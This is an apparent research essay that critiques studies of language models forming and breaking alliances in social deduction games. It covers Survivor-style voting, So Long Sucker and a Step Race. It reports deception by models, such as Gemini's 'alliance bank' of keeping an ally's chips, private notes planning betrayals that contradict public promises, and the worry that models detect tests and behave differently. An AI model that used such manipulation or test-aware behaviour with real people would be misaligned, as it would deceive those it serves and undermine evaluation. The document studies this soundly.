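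Models in these games also get no reward for winning. They might aim more consistently for a final against opponents they can beat if winning earned them something, or the instruction to win might already be enough. In a funding proposal, Murphy planned to study the effect of monetary incentives and warned that models might recognise the game as a test and change their behaviour, or might be able to manipulate others and choose not to. A low rate of betrayal in the logs could therefore reflect restraint, poor planning or indifference to the result.

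The simplest calculation uses only the votes. It takes the random-vote baseline used for private-chat partners in the Elimination Game and applies it to recent co-voters, the remaining opponents who voted for the same target as the voter in the previous round. For each number of players left, the expected number of votes against recent co-voters is the sum of each voter's chance of picking one at random. If alliances break as the outsiders run out, the actual number should start well below the expected number and move towards it.

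The sample game shows how this can go wrong. With five players left, the number of votes against co-voters expected by chance is two, and there were two. One was ZJLW's vote against QSZX. Both had voted for HQKM in the previous round, but they weren't allies, and ZJLW's partner XTFR had voted the other way. Players often agree on a weak target without making a deal, so an analyst might count two players as partners only after several shared votes, or search their private messages for promises.

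The calculation also fails for a bloc of three that has just removed the last outsider. All three members voted together in the previous round, so any vote among them must be against a co-voter. Both the actual rate and the chance rate are therefore 100%, even if the bloc has broken up bitterly.

For that round, a better measure is how often a player votes against whichever of its two remaining opponents it has shared more votes with. Random voting would do this half the time. A rate below 50% would suggest that the closest pairs tend to stay together, as XTFR and PXBB did (PXBB had shared three votes with XTFR and at most two with ZJLW). A rate above 50% would suggest that players turn on their closest allies, perhaps because a good ally is also popular with the jury.

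If all 999 games had seven players, they would contain 2,997 votes with three players left. The standard error on a rate near 50% would be at most about 1.6 percentage points, even if the three votes in each game were perfectly correlated. It would be somewhat larger after excluding players who had voted equally often with each opponent, but a five-point difference from chance would probably still be detectable. The first step would be to check the size of each game, because the paper's analysis of jury votes uses 3,601 ballots, whereas 999 juries of five would cast 4,995.

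*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) has already compared votes with chance in this way. It tested ten models on 22 social games, including a version of *Survivor* with a jury. One of its measures is how often a model that calls for a player's removal then votes to remove that player, compared with a random move. This measure covers calls for removal, not promises to spare a player, but researchers could use the same method to check promises against votes.

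The results from He and colleagues also suggest that such a study needs many games. Although each model played 54 games of *Survivor*, the rankings in the family containing *Survivor* and one other alliance game were the least stable of the five. When they split the data into random halves, the reliability was 0.55, compared with 0.89 to 0.94 for three of the other families. The models were mostly small, with GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o at the top, so how often they voted as announced may not carry over to the stronger models in *Agent Island*.

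## A six-model Survivor game in which the players knew each other's names

In *Agent Island*, players had random labels and couldn't tell which models they were facing. In a game played in spring 2026, the six players used their real names: GPT-5.4 (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI), Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) and Sonar Pro (Perplexity). Claude, GPT and Kimi formed a bloc. It broke up with four players left, when Claude and Kimi voted GPT out with the help of the only remaining player outside the bloc.

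The game took place on AI Roundtable, a website where users put a question to several language models at once. An unnamed host entered each vote as a separate question. The first vote is Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate · 6 models*, the second is *AI Roundtable Debate · 5 models* and the fourth is *AI Roundtable Debate · 3 models*. The third vote and the final are both titled *AI Roundtable Debate · 4 models*, because the final had four jurors. From the third vote on, each question lists the earlier results. These match the earlier records except for one error in the final, so the records almost certainly belong to one game. The records are undated, but felix089 (2026) announced the website in *Show HN* on 24 March.

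Opper sells access to language models, and the website advertises its services. A language model writes the summary of each debate, and the summaries are wrong or doubtful in places, so the votes and the players' own words are better evidence.

### A straw poll before every vote

In the debates Wunderlich describes in *About the AI Roundtable*, each model first answers alone. If the models disagree, each sees the others' names, votes and reasons, and answers again. The first answers work as a straw poll, and there is no secret ballot.

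The host told players they could send secret messages by naming the recipient, but the software showed the messages to everyone. In the first round, Gemini and Grok remarked on a secret message that Claude had sent to itself. Messages that players sent in their second answers came too late to affect that round's vote, because the models answered at the same time.

The host also promised to show players all previous votes and responses. But in the second question the host told them only that Grok had left, and in later ones listed only who had voted for whom, so players probably couldn't see what they had promised each other in earlier rounds. In the second round, Kimi attributed Grok's removal to scattered votes, although the result had been 5–1.

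The table gives each player's vote, with the straw-poll vote first if the player changed it.

| Voter | 6 players left | 5 left | 4 left | 3 left | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | GPT, then Grok | GPT, then Gemini | Sonar, then GPT | none (timed out) | (finalist) |
| Sonar | Kimi, then Grok | Kimi, then GPT | GPT | Claude | (finalist) |
| Claude | Sonar, then Grok | Gemini | GPT | Claude | Kimi |
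| GPT | Grok | Sonar, then Gemini | Sonar | (on the jury) | Kimi |
| Gemini | Grok | Gemini, then GPT | (on the jury) | (on the jury) | Kimi |
| Grok | Claude | (on the jury) | (on the jury) | (on the jury) | Kimi |
| Result | Grok leaves, 5–1 | Gemini leaves, 3–2 | GPT leaves, 3–1 | Claude leaves, 2–0 | Kimi wins, 4–0 |

### How the bloc formed and broke

After the first straw poll, Claude offered GPT and Gemini a lasting alliance. One round later, it proposed an alliance with GPT and Kimi against Gemini. GPT and Kimi both switched their votes to Gemini, and Kimi described the three allies as a "voting bloc". In the same round, Claude told GPT that they could work together in future, and told Kimi that they could "reassess GPT next round".

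In the summary, Opper credits Claude's secret messages with winning over GPT and Kimi. The messages in the record can't have persuaded them, because Claude wrote those messages while GPT and Kimi were writing their final answers. Claude must have made the proposal in its first answer, since Sonar and Kimi both responded to it.

With four players left, Sonar was the only outsider. The straw poll was tied, with Claude and Sonar voting against GPT, and GPT and Kimi voting against Sonar. Claude argued that if Sonar left, GPT and Kimi would "turn on me immediately". It urged Sonar to stay with it, saying they would both lose otherwise.

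Like Cal in the earlier example, Claude suspected its two allies of having a pact. It expected a 2–2 tie, and the host had given no rule for breaking one. But the voting record gave Claude little reason to be certain that its allies would drop it. All three had voted for Grok and then for Gemini, so GPT and Kimi had voted together no more often than either had with Claude. On that record alone, Claude's chance of being dropped was about one in three, which is too low to justify defecting even if a fair coin settles the tie.

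Kimi made the tie-break unnecessary by switching its vote to eliminate GPT, which it called "the biggest jury threat". It accepted that this "breaks the old alliance". The host hadn't mentioned a jury, so Kimi probably assumed there would be one because the question described the game as "Survivor-style". Sonar wanted GPT out "to break the dominant alliance before final 3". GPT still voted to eliminate Sonar, which it considered unpredictable, and argued that "A strong player can still be managed if voting lines are stable."

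Kimi's reason is similar to the theory's prediction that the weaker players will remove the strongest, but the vote came a round earlier than predicted. If Kimi was the second-strongest player, it should have kept GPT as a shield for one more vote. If it thought Claude was also stronger than itself, removing GPT made sense.

Kimi may also have voted as it did to avoid a tie, which it said would create uncertainty. In each of the first three rounds, it changed its vote after the straw poll and ended up in the majority. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) found a similar tendency when models voted on answers to science questions. The first answer to receive a vote was selected 67.8% of the time when models could see earlier votes, compared with 54.1% when they could not. So the straw poll may have influenced Kimi's betrayal as much as any thought about the final did.

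### A self-vote and a unanimous jury

With three players left, Claude voted for itself, although the rules eliminated anyone who did so. Claude had probably lost track of which player it was, though Opper's summary calls the vote "strategic self-immolation". Claude wrote about itself in the third person and urged Kimi and Sonar to stop following Claude's lead. Gemini had made the same mistake in the second round's straw poll and called it a "catastrophic hallucination" when it changed its vote.

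Sonar also voted for Claude and wrote that Claude had received three votes in the first round and one in the third. The correct numbers were one and zero. Kimi didn't vote because its response timed out. This round is therefore very weak evidence of how the last three players choose whom to take to the final.

All four jurors then chose Kimi over Sonar. GPT praised Kimi for "navigating alliances and maintaining trust" and didn't mention that Kimi, its ally, had voted it out. The other three jurors praised Kimi for always voting with the majority. By that standard, betraying GPT helped Kimi, because it kept Kimi in the majority.

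Gemini's vote is more surprising, because Kimi had helped to remove Gemini, while Sonar had voted with Gemini against GPT. Gemini complained that Sonar had "wasted a vote on GPT" in that round, though Gemini had cast the same vote.

GPT's and Gemini's votes for Kimi don't show that they had forgiven it. The question to the jurors listed the earlier votes but didn't mention any alliances or remind them that they had been players. The finalists made no speeches, and because the jurors all agreed, there was probably no second round of answers. GPT may have been judging only a list of votes. Even if it did resent being voted out, it had little reason to prefer Sonar, which had voted against it twice.

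The list also wrongly included a vote by Kimi against Claude. This probably made no difference, because Kimi had been in the majority every time it did vote. Murphy measured favouritism by jurors towards their own company, but that can't explain the result either, because no juror came from the same company as either finalist.

### A strong name as a reason for removal

Because the players knew each other's names, they had something to argue about before anyone had made a move. In the first round, GPT and Gemini targeted Grok for its reputation as provocative and unpredictable. In the second, Kimi argued for removing GPT because of its dominant market position. Claude said Gemini had Google's resources behind it and ranked first on reasoning benchmarks.

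Market share doesn't help a model survive a vote, but it could help the model win over a jury. In the second round, Gemini warned that GPT's reputation would make it the "default winner" of a final. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* provides some evidence for this. GPT-5's answer became the group's choice in 40.9% of tasks when voters could see which model had written each answer, compared with 29.8% when the answers were anonymous. Some of the increase came from GPT-5 voting for itself more often. If a famous name does attract votes in the final, opponents have a good reason to eliminate that model earlier.

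But the reasons that models give are weak evidence that fame made someone a target, because models can find a reason to remove anyone. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 5 models* seems to be a discarded attempt at the second round, with almost the same question but no second answers. In it, Claude and Kimi voted to remove GPT, saying it was the best known, while Sonar voted to remove Kimi, saying it was the least known.

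Their first votes are more useful because the models cast them before seeing each other's answers. In one of two separate six-player debates, all six players eventually voted for GPT, including GPT itself, which decided that joining the largest group was safest. In the other, Grok argued that ChatGPT's market dominance made it the biggest threat.

Across these two debates, the discarded poll and the first two rounds of the main game, the other players cast 23 first votes, and 10 went to GPT. Random voting would give it about 5. Kimi voted for GPT all five times, while the remaining players did so in only 5 of 18 votes, close to the 4 expected by chance. GPT and Gemini each voted first for Grok in all three of the six-player games. Some models seem to have favourite targets, but there is little sign that models generally vote for the most famous player.

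The order of the options might also explain these habits. GPT was the third option in all five votes, and Grok was the fourth in all three that included it. Kimi's first vote went to someone else only when four players were left. In that round, GPT had moved up to second on the list, and the question showed for the first time that GPT and Kimi had been voting together. Repeating the questions with the options in random order would show whether the models were responding to the names or their positions.

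The main game could easily have gone differently. Claude voted for GPT in the discarded poll but for Gemini in the game. If it had voted for GPT both times, the bloc of Claude, GPT and Kimi might never have formed. The game shows that a bloc can break in this way, but not how often this happens.

A player's conduct can also outweigh its reputation. In another five-player debate, the host told the models that Claude had voted against Grok in the previous round. Claude lost 4–0, and Sonar explained its vote by calling Claude the aggressor.

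### Experiments that hide or change the names

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested the effect of labels directly. In one of their games, 9 to 25 agents from three to five model families, such as Qwen and Gemma, voted to remove each other until a small group was left. The agents shared a goal, and none lost anything by being removed. In some runs they could see which family each agent belonged to, while in others they saw no family labels or false ones.

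The researchers sorted the agents into groups by recording which ones adopted the votes that others had sent them. They measured how well these groups matched the families, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The averages were between 0.02 and 0.08 without labels, and between 0.55 and 0.76 with correct labels. When the labels were false, the agents grouped mainly by those labels, and they also formed groups when colours replaced the family names. Each average came from 50 runs, so this is much stronger evidence than the Opper game.

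Del Giudice and colleagues showed that agents with the same label tend to vote together, even when the label carries no reputation. They didn't test whether a famous name attracts votes for removal, and they used fairly small models with no reason to compete. In the Opper game, every player had a different name, so a shared label could matter only if players invented a broader category. Gemini did this in the discarded poll, privately proposing an alliance of "the major foundational models" and suggesting that they remove Sonar as an outsider.

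Peer Arena, another contest between language models, comes closer to testing the effect of reputation. The Limitless podcast *Testing AI Morality in Competitive Social Games* describes 298 games in which five models debated and then voted for the one that should survive. Some games showed the models' names and others hid them. The hosts report that hiding the names changed the results, but they call the change slight at one point and considerable at another, and give no figure.

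## Games with no jury: So Long Sucker and the Step Race

Without a jury, a group of $m$ allies who outlast everyone else must lose $m-1$ members instead of $m-2$. So even a pair can't stay together to the end, and the ally who loses has no later vote to take revenge with.

Independent developers have run language models in two games without a jury, So Long Sucker and the Step Race. Neither game has elimination votes, so a betrayal here means any broken agreement, such as refusing to return an ally's chips. If models behave differently in these games than in games with a jury, the reason could be the missing jury, the missing votes or any other difference in the rules.

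### How So Long Sucker works

John Nash and three other game theorists invented So Long Sucker in 1950. Hausner, Nash and colleagues (1964) give the rules in a paper of the same name. Each of the four players starts with seven chips of their own colour, and everyone can see who holds which chips.

1. The player whose turn it is places one chip, of any colour they hold, on the table or on top of a pile.
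2. That player chooses who moves next, from among the players whose colour isn't in the pile. If every colour is in it, the turn goes to the player whose latest chip is furthest down.
3. When two chips of the same colour land on top of each other, the player of that colour captures the pile. They destroy one chip from it, keep the rest and move next.
4. Chips of other colours are prisoners. Their holder can play them, destroy them or give them away at any time. Players can't give away chips of their own colour.
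5. A player who gets the turn with no chips is out, unless somebody gives them a prisoner. The turn then goes back to whoever gave it to them.

The last survivor wins, even with no chips. Players may make any agreement they like at the table, but the rules don't enforce it.

De Carufel and Jerade (2024) give an example of a typical deal in *So Long Sucker*. Yellow is short of chips, and Red wants to capture a pile with a red chip on top. Yellow plays a blue chip as a new pile and gives Red the turn. Red plays a red chip on the red one, captures the pile, destroys a blue chip from it and gives Yellow the yellow chip that was underneath.

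Red could also keep the yellow chip. Suppose the blue chip was Yellow's last. Red moves again after the capture, starts a new pile with another red chip and gives Yellow the turn. Yellow has nothing to play and is out unless Blue or Green gives Yellow a chip. A doomed player can still help Red's rivals by passing them the turn or a prisoner, but only before leaving the game.

De Carufel and Jerade also worked out who wins when only two players and their two colours remain. They ignore gifts of chips, because neither player has any reason to rescue the other. Eliminating the third player can lose the game. Suppose Red has just knocked out Yellow. The only chip on the table is red, Red has one red chip left, and Blue has one blue chip. The turn goes back to Red. If Red starts a new pile, Blue plays the blue chip, and Red has nothing left to play. If Red captures the red chip instead, Red has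 to destroy one of the two chips and play the other. Blue then plays, and Red is again out of chips.

With two players left, So Long Sucker has no luck or hidden information, and it can't go on forever because every capture destroys a chip. So from any position, one of them can force a win. An ally who can see that they would lose the two-player ending should turn on their partner while a third player is still in the game. The weaker finalist in a jury game has less reason to do this, because the jury might still choose them. Few players could calculate the ending of So Long Sucker that far ahead, though.

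### Longer games favoured Gemini, even in silence

In January 2026, a developer who posts as lout332 ran 162 games with four language models: Gemini 3 Flash (Google), GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI), Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) and Qwen3 32B (Alibaba). The models made 15,736 decisions in total. They played each other in 146 games, and four copies of Gemini played each other in the other 16.

*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a write-up by lout332, reports as its main result that short and long games had different winners. GPT-OSS won 67% of games in which players started with three chips but only 10% of those with seven, while Gemini won 9% and 90%. The three-chip figures come from silent games and the seven-chip figures from games in which the players could talk, according to the breakdown in *Deception Scales*, an Apart Research results page for the same 146 games. The figures therefore don't separate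 the effect of game length from the effect of talking.

| Model | 3 chips, silent | 3 chips, talking | 5 chips, silent | 5 chips, talking | 7 chips, silent | 7 chips, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3% | 34.9% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4% | 32.6% | 40% | 35% | 20% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.6% | 16.3% | 15% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.7% | 16.3% | 5% | – | 10% | 0% |

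The game counts come from *SLS-Bench v1*, a later ranking on the same website, which lists 43 games with three chips, 20 with five and 10 with seven. Its win rates match the silent columns wherever both pages give figures. The counts add up to 73, half of 146, so there were probably as many talking games of each length.

In games without talking, Gemini's win rate rose from 9% in short games to 70% in long, seven-chip games, so most of its advantage in long games can't have come from deceptive messages. Talking made the clearest difference in short games, where Gemini went from 4 wins in 43 games to 15. In seven-chip games, it went from 7 wins in 10 to 9, which could easily be chance, though Gemini also had less room to improve. Ten games are too few for a precise estimate, since 9 wins in 10 are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

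lout332 concludes that Gemini's manipulation "compounds over time" and that simple tests therefore underestimate the risk of deception. The table supports a more modest claim, that a model's rank in short games is a poor guide to its rank in long ones.

### The alliance bank

The tactic that attracted most attention was Gemini's "alliance bank". lout332 describes it in four steps:

1. Gemini offers to hold an ally's chips "for safekeeping".
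2. It calls the arrangement "our alliance bank".
3. It promises to give the chips back "once the board is clean".
4. It announces that the bank is closed and keeps them.

In one game, Gemini (playing Red) told Yellow that it had no chips and no prisoners left and that the bank was now closed. Gemini went on to win.

Under the 1964 rules, players can't hand over chips of their own colour, so the deposits must have been prisoners or chips Gemini had captured, unless lout332's software worked differently. The bank is therefore a variant of the deal between Red and Yellow. In that deal, Red has to keep its promise as soon as it captures the pile, so Yellow finds out at once whether it has. With the bank, the promise comes due later, when the ally is closer to running out of chips. By the time the ally discovers the betrayal, it may have nothing left to fight back with.

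Gemini also decides when the board counts as clean. The pacts in *Agent Island*'s sample game had a similar weakness, because each player judged for itself whether a partner's behaviour had released it from its promise. If Gemini promised to return chips and never meant to, the promise was a lie, however carefully it worded the condition, so lout332's argument that Gemini "never technically lied" is hard to accept.

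It is unclear how often any of this happened. lout332 counted 23 mentions of "alliance bank" in the games between different models. Several mentions could come from one game, so the number of games with a bank may be small. Apart Research also reports the number 23, but as the total of Gemini's alliance proposals of every kind, so one of the two labels may be wrong. Nobody has published how many of the banks kept an ally's chips, or how many of those games Gemini won.

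The write-up also attributes 237 "gaslighting phrases" to Gemini, the total for "look at the board" (89), "obviously" (67), "as promised" (45) and "you're hallucinating" (36). Some of these remarks may have been fair. lout332 accepted in a later discussion that Kimi had trouble keeping track of the game, so an opponent could have been right to tell Kimi to look at the board.

### Private plans and public promises

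Players in lout332's games could also use an optional tool to write private notes. In one note, Gemini planned to join Blue against Yellow, who was weak, and then betray Blue. In public, it offered to work with Yellow. This is better evidence of a planned betrayal than most quotations from the Elimination Game, because Gemini stated the whole plan privately.

lout332 logged 107 cases in which private notes contradicted public statements and, in a post on the forum Hacker News, attributed all of them to Gemini. Apart Research's breakdown gives Gemini fewer than half:

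| Model | Private notes | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 307 | 38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 116 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89 | 41 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0 | 9 |

GPT-OSS wrote no notes to contradict, so at least part of the count is wrong. If the other figures are right, Gemini contradicted itself far more often per note than Kimi or Qwen did. That would fit lout332's description of Gemini as the most deliberate deceiver, but the nine cases attributed to GPT-OSS would have to be explained first.

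lout332 also infers from the missing notes that GPT-OSS made promises without any internal sense of what was true. The inference is weak, because a model can reason before it answers without using an optional tool. A Hacker News reader made a similar point, warning that a thinking space separate from the models' own reasoning might not work as intended.

A model may also mislead a partner that it has no reason to betray. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.4 agents into a resource-gathering game, with prompts that mentioned neither deception nor strategy. They found deception in 28.65% of messages when all the agents had compatible goals, compared with 21.65% when the agents were competing. So a mismatch between a model's notes and its messages is weak evidence of a planned betrayal, unless the notes contain the plan.

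### Four copies of Gemini, and whether betrayal is inevitable

When four copies of Gemini played each other, the alliance bank disappeared and they talked about keeping a "rotation", in which everyone takes turns fairly. lout332 counted 377 mentions of rotation in these 16 games (about 24 per game), compared with a total of 12 in all the games between different models. Each copy won about a quarter of the games.

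Each of those 16 games still had a winner and three losers. A rotation can produce a winner without anyone breaking it, so the rotation need not have ended in betrayal each time, even though lout332 calls betrayal "mathematically required to win".

Suppose Blue, Green, Red and Yellow take turns in that order, and each always plays a chip of their own colour on the same pile. No two neighbouring chips match, so nobody captures anything. Once all four colours are in the pile, the rules require the turn to pass to the next player in the rotation. When all the chips are gone, Blue gets the turn and is out. The turn goes back to Yellow and then to Red, who are also out. Green is the only player left and wins with no chips.

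All four have kept their agreement, but Blue, Red and Yellow would each have done better to break it if they had foreseen this. The rules therefore make betrayal tempting but not necessary. The same was true of a voting bloc of three, whose members could agree from the start to compete once the outsiders had gone. A reader of lout332's forum post, also called *So Long Sucker*, suggested that a player could also avoid deceit by openly offering a deal with a stated chance of betrayal.

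The even win rates in the Gemini games are equally consistent with peaceful rotation and constant betrayal. One of the four copies has to win each game, so their average would be 25% even if they betrayed each other at every opportunity. In the invented rotation above, chance decides who starts, so each colour would also win about a quarter of the games. lout332 hasn't reported how the 16 games ended, but the logs could show who made the first capture after the rotation began and whether the victim had been relying on a promise.

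lout332's explanation for the change is that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits the weak. It may instead have been easier for four copies of one model to agree, since each would probably have proposed much the same thing. A rotation also needs players who can follow the game, which Kimi often couldn't. Games between four copies of Kimi or Qwen would help to separate these explanations, but lout332 has not published any.

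### Objections, human players and a ranking that doesn't add up

Readers on Hacker News complained that the write-up read as if a language model had written it, and that this made the conclusions hard to trust. The developer, lout332, replied that language models had helped with the website's text and that the site should say so more clearly, but that a program had run and logged the games and a human had reviewed the analysis of the messages.

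Some readers also tried the public version of the game. One found that the bots repeated themselves, kept saying it was the player's first move long after that move had passed, and asked for a donation that blocked the game. lout332 fixed the donation fault. Another reader beat all three bots without negotiating. Asked why the bots played so badly, lout332 said that the website used lighter models to save money, and that short games against a person exposed a model's weaknesses faster than the long games in the study. That may be right, but the reports are still a reason to check the study's logs for confused play before interpreting the models' moves as strategy.

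A reader of the forum post objected that Gemini had faced three small open models, which "isn't much of a contest". lout332 agreed that Kimi had struggled and said a broader tournament with more models would have cost too much. So the alliance bank might work on a player who has lost track of the chips but fail against a stronger one.

lout332 then let the public play against the models. The results are in a follow-up with the same main title, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*. People won 535 of 605 completed games, or 88.4%. lout332 concludes that the models' deception works on other models but not on people, since Gemini won 70% of seven-chip games against models and only 3.7% of games against people.

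But the 70% comes from the silent games, in which Gemini couldn't have deceived anyone with a message. The 3.7% is also close to the average of 3.9% for the three models that shared the 11.6% of games people lost. The comparison shows that people were much better at the game, but it is no evidence that Gemini's tactics in particular had stopped working.

These games offer some evidence that the three models did not form a bloc against the human, who was usually the strongest player. When the models destroyed captured chips, they chose another model's chips 86% of the time, compared with 67% if they had picked among their three opponents at random. Three copies of Gemini did no better than other teams, losing 88% of 25 games, so if Gemini does cooperate with its copies, that didn't help them here.

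*SLS-Bench v1* combines the games against models and people into one ranking, with Gemini first on 49.3 points, GPT-OSS second on 37.1 and Kimi third on 28.0. The paper lists 698 games in total, but its 146 games between models and 605 games with people add up to 751. It also lists six models as fully scored, but only three have a combined score.

Qwen has no combined score because its seven-chip results are supposedly missing, although the same page shows that it won none of its ten games. With those results and the published weights, Qwen would score about 31 points and take third place from Kimi. lout332 calls the ranking exploratory and plans a second version, in which every model will face the same three opponents in at least 20 games per setting. The new version will also count promises and broken deals. If it records how many players were left when each deal was broken, it could show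 at what stage of the game agreements break.

### The Step Race

lechmazur, in *Multi-Agent Step Race Benchmark*, describes a race for three models in which nobody is eliminated. In each round, the players talk in public and then secretly choose to move 1, 3 or 5 steps. Players who choose the same number stay where they are. The first to reach the finish line, which is 16 to 24 steps away, wins. If several cross it together, the one who has gone furthest wins, and ties share the victory.

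The players make much faster progress if they coordinate. Let $p_x$ be the chance that each player chooses $x$ steps. A player who chooses $x$ then gains, on average,

$$x(1-p_x)^2,$$

because neither opponent may choose the same number. If all three maximise their expected steps in a single round and play alike, they choose 5 about 56% of the time, 3 about 43% and 1 about 1%. Each gains just under one step per round. By taking turns at 1, 3 and 5, they would gain three.

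After six rounds of taking turns, all three players have moved 18 steps. If the finish line is at 18, they share the win and nobody has to betray anyone. If it is at 21, whoever is due to take 5 next will win. Another player can block that move by also choosing 5, but then the third player can win with a 3. The two who are about to lose have nothing more to gain from the agreement, but each would prefer that the other do the blocking.

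One of lechmazur's quotations comes from a game that reached the same score. Claude Opus 4.5 complained that all three players had sworn to take 3 and then taken 5, which left them tied at 18. The promise was odd, since keeping it would also have made them collide, but each player presumably hoped to be the only one to break it.

lechmazur reports that large models "charm first, then knife their partners late". The published charts show how often models collide, which moves they choose, how much they talk and how often they win. None of them shows broken promises by round, so the claim about timing rests on lechmazur's impression of the games.

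The ranking covers 5,185 matches and includes models from as late as the end of 2025. GPT-5 came first, winning 64% of its games when shared wins count as fractions. But a simple program that always plays 5 and never speaks won 42%, where an average player would win a third. It ranked above 43 of the 68 language-model entries, so a model can do well in this race without winning over the other players.

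Success in the Elimination Game didn't carry over to the Step Race either. GPT-4.5 Preview led the Elimination Game ranking in March 2025 but won only 23% of its Step Race games. GPT-OSS 120B won 24% and Kimi K2 won 18%, which supports the objection that Gemini's opponents in So Long Sucker were weak.

A betrayed player can retaliate until the race ends. Gemini 3 Pro told an opponent that it was "comfortable taking last place to punish your greed". DeepSeek V3.2 said it was colliding with one player so that another would win. These messages also come from a list of entertaining examples, but they suggest why betrayal might come late. The other players have several rounds to block someone who breaks an agreement early, but they can't respond if the agreement is broken on the winning move.

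To test this, someone could compare each player's last announced move with the move it made, and sort the results by how close the leader was to the finish. If players broke their announcements more often near the end, that would support lechmazur's description. The comparison should leave out rounds where a player announced several different numbers, as some did, because it would be unclear which promise the player had broken.

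## Do finalists who betrayed their allies win the jury?

A betrayed ally usually ends up on the jury, so the least a betrayal is likely to cost is that ally's vote. Take an invented jury of five who vote independently, each with a 60% chance of choosing a particular finalist. That finalist wins 68.3% of the time. If one of the five is a betrayed ally who is certain to vote for the opponent, the finalist needs three of the other four votes and wins only 47.5% of the time. (In the earlier example with Ana, Ben and Cal, 0.6 was Ben's chance of winning the whole final. Here it is the chance of winning each juror.)

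One vote matters this much because small juries are often close. The fifth juror decides the result only when the other four split 2–2. If each of them favours the finalist with probability $p$, changing the fifth juror's probability by $\Delta$ changes the finalist's chance of winning by

$$\Delta \times 6p^2(1-p)^2.$$

When $p$ is 0.6, the other four jurors split evenly 34.6% of the time. If the finalist has no chance of getting the fifth juror's vote, $\Delta$ is −0.6 and the finalist's chance of winning falls by 20.7 percentage points.

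| Jury | Finalist's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Five jurors, each 60% likely to vote for the finalist | 68.3% |
| The same, but one is certain to vote against | 47.5% |
| The same, but one is certain to vote for | 82.1% |
| Five jurors, each 50% likely | 50.0% |
| Nine jurors, each 60% likely | 73.3% |
| The same, but one is certain to vote against | 59.4% |

How much a betrayal hurts a finalist depends on how the ally would have voted otherwise. If the ally would certainly have supported the finalist after being voted out by somebody else, the betrayal lowers the finalist's chance of winning by 34.6 percentage points. If all five jurors become 10 percentage points less likely to support the finalist, the damage is almost as great as losing one juror's vote for certain.

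A betrayal can still improve a finalist's chances if it leaves a weaker opponent in the final. To get back to a 68.3% chance of winning after losing one juror, the finalist would need each of the other four to be about 72% likely to vote for it, up from 60%.

### What jurors in the Elimination Game objected to

Jurors in the Elimination Game vote to remove one of the two finalists and give a reason. lechmazur published summaries of these reasons for four models that lost finals. Jurors considered Llama 3.3 70B more self-serving and cutthroat than its opponents, and thought Mistral Large 2 put short-term gains ahead of trust. They objected to Amazon Nova Pro's manipulative tactics and found Claude 3.5 Haiku opportunistic and not always transparent. In all four summaries, jurors credited the winners with integrity.

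No broken promises appear in the summaries, so this apparent jury penalty may not be for betrayal. Players can seem self-serving without betraying anyone, or seem honest after quietly betraying an ally. The summaries also cover only finals that these models lost, and jurors may have said similar things about them in finals they won. Because the host asked jurors whom to remove rather than who deserved to win, they also had more reason to look for faults.

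Jurors who cited the winner's integrity may also have been repeating what the winner had just told them. In the statements that lechmazur quotes, finalists often describe themselves as honest and their opponents as selfish. Mistral Large 2 accused an opponent of "often backstabbing allies", and Grok 2 accused one of "deception and broken promises". DeepSeek R1 told an ally before a vote that they would present their alliance to the jury as strategic and loyal.

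DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Mistral Large 2 instead each criticised an opponent for playing passively, which suggests they expected jurors to reward bold moves. The quotations are a selection, so they can't show which argument worked better.

### The betrayal charts of spring 2025

lechmazur also published bar charts of how often each model voted against a private-chat partner and how often it won after reaching the final. Readers discussed them on Hacker News in early April 2025. The charts they saw were newer than the ranking of 9 March, because they included Gemini 2.5. The figures here are the readers' descriptions of the charts.

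One reader said the Claude models betrayed partners most and were rarely betrayed themselves. Another pointed out that GPT-4.5 had the best rating and one of the lowest betrayal rates. In the March ranking, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking were nearly tied for first. So models with very different betrayal rates could do about equally well, at least on a rating that mostly rewards survival.

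Their results with juries also differed, with o3-mini winning 63% of its finals and o1 slightly more than half. This gap of about 12 points may be partly luck. As of March, each model had played about 400 games. If each reached the final at the average rate of one game in four, it played about 100 finals. With samples of that size, the gap has a standard error of 7 points, so two equally persuasive models could produce it. The quoted speeches don't explain the gap, since both models appealed to fairness and integrity.

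The same reader noticed that o3-mini and DeepSeek had the most first places, although neither led the ranking, and suggested that they took more risks. Playing more games may also have raised their totals, because the chart counts wins without dividing by games played. In March, o3-mini had played 394 games and DeepSeek R1 had played 434, compared with 306 for GPT-4.5.

That doesn't explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had 458 games in March and a higher rating than o3-mini or either DeepSeek model. If those counts were still roughly right in April, it was surviving longer on average but winning less often. Juries may have punished it for betraying allies, or it may often have finished third or fourth and so not faced a jury. Its win rate in finals would help distinguish these explanations, but the readers didn't mention it.

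### Why betrayal can pay even if juries punish it

One Hacker News reader asked whether anyone had plotted wins against betrayals. That chart could easily mislead, because winning requires reaching the final as well as persuading the jury.

Suppose loyal players reach the final in 25% of their games and win 60% of those finals, while players who betray an ally reach it in 40% and win 45%. Loyal players then win 15% of their games and betrayers win 18%, so betrayal is the better strategy even though the jury dislikes it. The Claude models can therefore have high ratings even though jurors complain about selfish finalists.

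Good players may also betray more often, so looking only at finals doesn't solve the problem. In the next invented example, a strong and a weak model each play 100 finals against various opponents, and betrayal lowers each model's win rate by 10 percentage points.

| Model | Won after a betrayal | Won without a betrayal | Won overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 44 of 80 (55%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 57% |
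| Weak | 7 of 20 (35%) | 36 of 80 (45%) | 43% |
| Both together | 51 of 100 (51%) | 49 of 100 (49%) | 50% |

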